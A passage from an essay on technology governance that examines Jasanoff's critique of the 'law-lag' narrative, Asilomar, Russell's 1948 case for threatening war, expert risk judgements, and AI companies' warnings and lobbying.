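Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, objects to the idea that science races ahead while law and ethics try to catch up, which she calls the "law-lag narrative." Her objection rests on the theory that law and science shape each other, so treating law as the follower "profoundly misrepresents" them, according to the abstract of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*. American law, for example, expects universities to commercialize discoveries made with public money, so it was pushing biotechnology forward while people complained that the law had fallen behind.

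In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha explain why the story favours experts. Their main example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Many scientists remember it as a model of responsibility. The participants asked what would happen if a dangerous organism escaped, and in response set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment.

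The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left ethics and deliberate misuse off the agenda and invited nobody from the developing world. The meeting didn't consider the intentional release of modified organisms either, because the scientists felt unable to assess it reliably. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Genetically modified crops later set off decades of boycotts, lawsuits and trade disputes over the questions that Asilomar left out.

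On this account, whoever says that society is behind also decides what it is behind on. If people object, experts can say that they haven't understood the science. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this kind of self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has bred distrust in the long run.

Hurlbut also criticized claims of inevitability in his slides for a 2018 summit on gene editing, *Principles for Moving Forward, Lessons from Looking Back*. He quoted a prediction that editing inherited human genes was going to happen and that only the naïve thought otherwise, and called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The case for putting wisdom ahead of power begins from a similar prediction, that most dangerous technologies will arrive sooner or later. If enough funders and regulators believe it, nobody seriously considers refusing. But refusal is possible, and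 Jasanoff and her colleagues cite a 2011 report by Germany's Ethics Council on the genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Eleven members wanted to ban the procedure, and the other 13 would allow it only under tight restrictions, which parliament adopted.

Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm apply the criticism to AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023). They argue that AI did not surprise governments, because they had spent years funding it through research grants, tax breaks and national strategies. Companies also helped advise on the rules, and at least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI had ties to big technology companies. Doezema and Frahm say that calls for lawmakers to catch up hide earlier decisions that the public could have debated.

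They are right that governments helped to create AI, but that doesn't rule out a gap, because a government can speed up a technology and neglect to control it. The American government built the atomic bomb, and the Franck Report criticized the same government's lack of preparation. According to Aftergood (2016), who reviewed Jasanoff's *The Ethics of Invention* for *Nature*, Jasanoff herself argues that ethical deliberation has lagged behind innovation. She seems to object to the idea that the lag is natural and that experts should close it on everyone's behalf.

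Other legal scholars reject the story for different reasons. In *Runaway Technology*, Fairfield says that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recommends that legislators do less and leave judges to adapt old principles case by case, partly because companies can capture early regulation. That may work for ordinary harms, but courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, which would be too late if a disaster killed everyone. American courts also spent decades refusing to compensate most injured workers.

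The criticism of experts is strongest when they judge how much risk is acceptable. Around 2000, physicists assessed whether a new particle collider might produce a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. One team put the chance below 2 in 100 million. With six billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean an average of 120 deaths, though the physicists had good theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that scientists chosen by an experiment's organizers should not decide what risk is acceptable by their personal standards, which may be unrepresentative. Physicists are the right people to estimate the chance of disaster, but they have no special authority to decide whether a physics experiment justifies that risk.

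### Russell's threat of war

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy will do more harm than good. Some remedies for the wisdom gap would greatly concentrate power. Bostrom's hypothesis that the world is vulnerable to easily made weapons leads him towards worldwide surveillance, for instance. Russell wanted a world government, and by the late 1940s he thought it might take a war to get one. The Spectator (1947) reported his view that only a world government with a monopoly on major weapons could stop countries from making atomic bombs in wartime.

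In a letter to Walter Marseille, an American, listed as *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*, Russell (1948) wrote that as soon as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, he had urged the countries that supported international control of atomic energy to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it allowed inspection. He did not think the Russians would yield without fighting, though he hoped he was wrong. He expected them to overrun western Europe, destroy every big town in England and send nearly all educated people to labour camps, where most would die. "Even at such a price," he wrote, "I think war would be worth while."

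In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, David Blitz defends Bertrand Russell by arguing that he publicly proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Similarly, a police officer who warns a suspect that he could face the death penalty unless he confesses wants a confession, not an execution. Perkins (1994) also distinguishes saying that the West should fight from saying that it should fight unless the Soviet Union agreed to controls.

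Many of Russell's listeners missed the distinction. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor, heard him speak at Westminster School in 1948 and remembered him calling for a nuclear attack. According to Bone, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 in 1950 to condemn Russell's statements on preventive war. Blitz's defence is persuasive for the public statements but weaker for the letter, because a threat is a poor way to prevent war if the person recommending it expects the other side to refuse. Blitz himself points out that the American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down without humiliation, and that Russell never answered him.

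A hypothetical calculation shows how a humane person could reach Russell's position. Suppose the threat had an even chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people, an average of 50 million deaths. Suppose also that without the threat there was a 20 per cent chance of a later nuclear war that killed a billion, an average of 200 million. The threat then looks merciful. If the chance of the later war was 4 per cent, the average falls to 40 million and the threat looks monstrous. Nobody in 1948 could know whether the chance was 20 per cent or 4. Eighty-one years without nuclear war don't prove that the lower figure was right, but they show that waiting was not hopeless, though Russell feared it was.

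If anything, Russell's mistake supports the claim that wisdom has lagged, since he understood the danger as well as anyone and still recommended a course that might have killed tens of millions. But it is also a strong reason not to trust whoever sees the gap most clearly to choose the remedy. Fear of extinction can make almost any lesser disaster seem worth risking, and people who feel that fear may be too sure of their odds.

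Ord's version partly guards against this, because he also counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. A supporter of world government or mass surveillance therefore has to weigh one existential risk against another. Ord's argument doesn't settle which risk is greater, though. Russell might have said in 1948 that he had already made this comparison, and he changed his policy after both sides had tested hydrogen bombs.

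### Warnings from the companies that build AI

Amodei says that humanity may be too immature for the technology his company sells. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn among the technology tycoons who have supported research on existential risk. Critics suspect that such people benefit from the warning because it makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and talented staff, and makes them the obvious people to advise governments. It may also bring rules that rivals can't afford to follow. If safety tests cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay for them, but one with $10 million would have to close.

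Another version of the charge is that companies talk about ethics to delay laws. Doezema and Frahm quote the research group Algorithm Watch, which called this "ethics washing" in 2019. They also report that the European Union's AI Act at first left out general-purpose systems, partly because large technology companies had lobbied to shift responsibility to the businesses that use those systems.

Evidence from 2026 supports both the critics and the companies. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2026 it campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The companies' White House accord and Anthropic's postponement of its next training run are both voluntary,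 though Anthropic gives something up by postponing.

However, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a group that supports AI regulation. The same month, it refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products. This is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose business over some limits, though a developer can more easily accept limits on what its customers do than on what it builds. Amodei's proposed legislation would go further by letting regulators block his own company from using a dangerous system internally.

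The idea that companies want rules to hurt small rivals fits the evidence less well. California's law on the most advanced AI, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The industry is also divided. Some of the richest investors in AI spend heavily on telling people that the warnings are exaggerated, which would be odd if warnings were simply good for business.

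None of this shows what anyone sincerely believes. A chief executive may be frightened and also enjoy the attention. Those who issue warnings have a harder time explaining why they continue to build. They usually answer that if careful companies stopped, careless ones would lead. This answer depends on the prediction that Hurlbut called self-fulfilling. It is reasonable if rivals would continue, but it also lets a company do what it wanted to do anyway, so outsiders should ask for evidence.

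When people profit from a claim, the sensible response is to check the evidence, as one would check fire statistics if a smoke alarm company said fires were common. Haldane, Russell and Einstein had no commercial interest in AI, and the case for the first three premises doesn't depend on any company's claims. Premise 4 does in part, because the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes mostly from AI companies. That evidence deserves less weight until outsiders can check it.

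### Accountability and a wider say

If the people who create a danger are not those who would suffer most of the harm, advancing wisdom ahead of power has to include giving the people at risk some control before the power grows, along with any better education or wiser advisers. Kemp wants societies to level wealth, power and access to information. Jasanoff and her colleagues want public deliberation that continues after the first decision, so people can reopen a question once they have lived with a technology. They point to a model that the US National Research Council proposed in 1996, in which the public helps choose which risks experts study, then revises the questions in light of the answers.

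For a germ laboratory, this would mean that scientists still estimate the chance of an escape, citizens decide what chance to tolerate, and inspectors with the power to close the laboratory check the result. Some information would have to stay secret, because publishing exactly how a pathogen could escape or spread might help an attacker.

Wider participation has other limits. A citizens' jury in California can't speak for people in Ethiopia, who would also die in a global pandemic but have no vote on American laboratories. Juries can be unwise too, although people who have spent weeks hearing evidence may choose differently from people answering a survey. Deliberation also takes time. Citizens could decide in advance who may launch a nuclear weapon and how many people must agree, but they couldn't meet during a missile attack.
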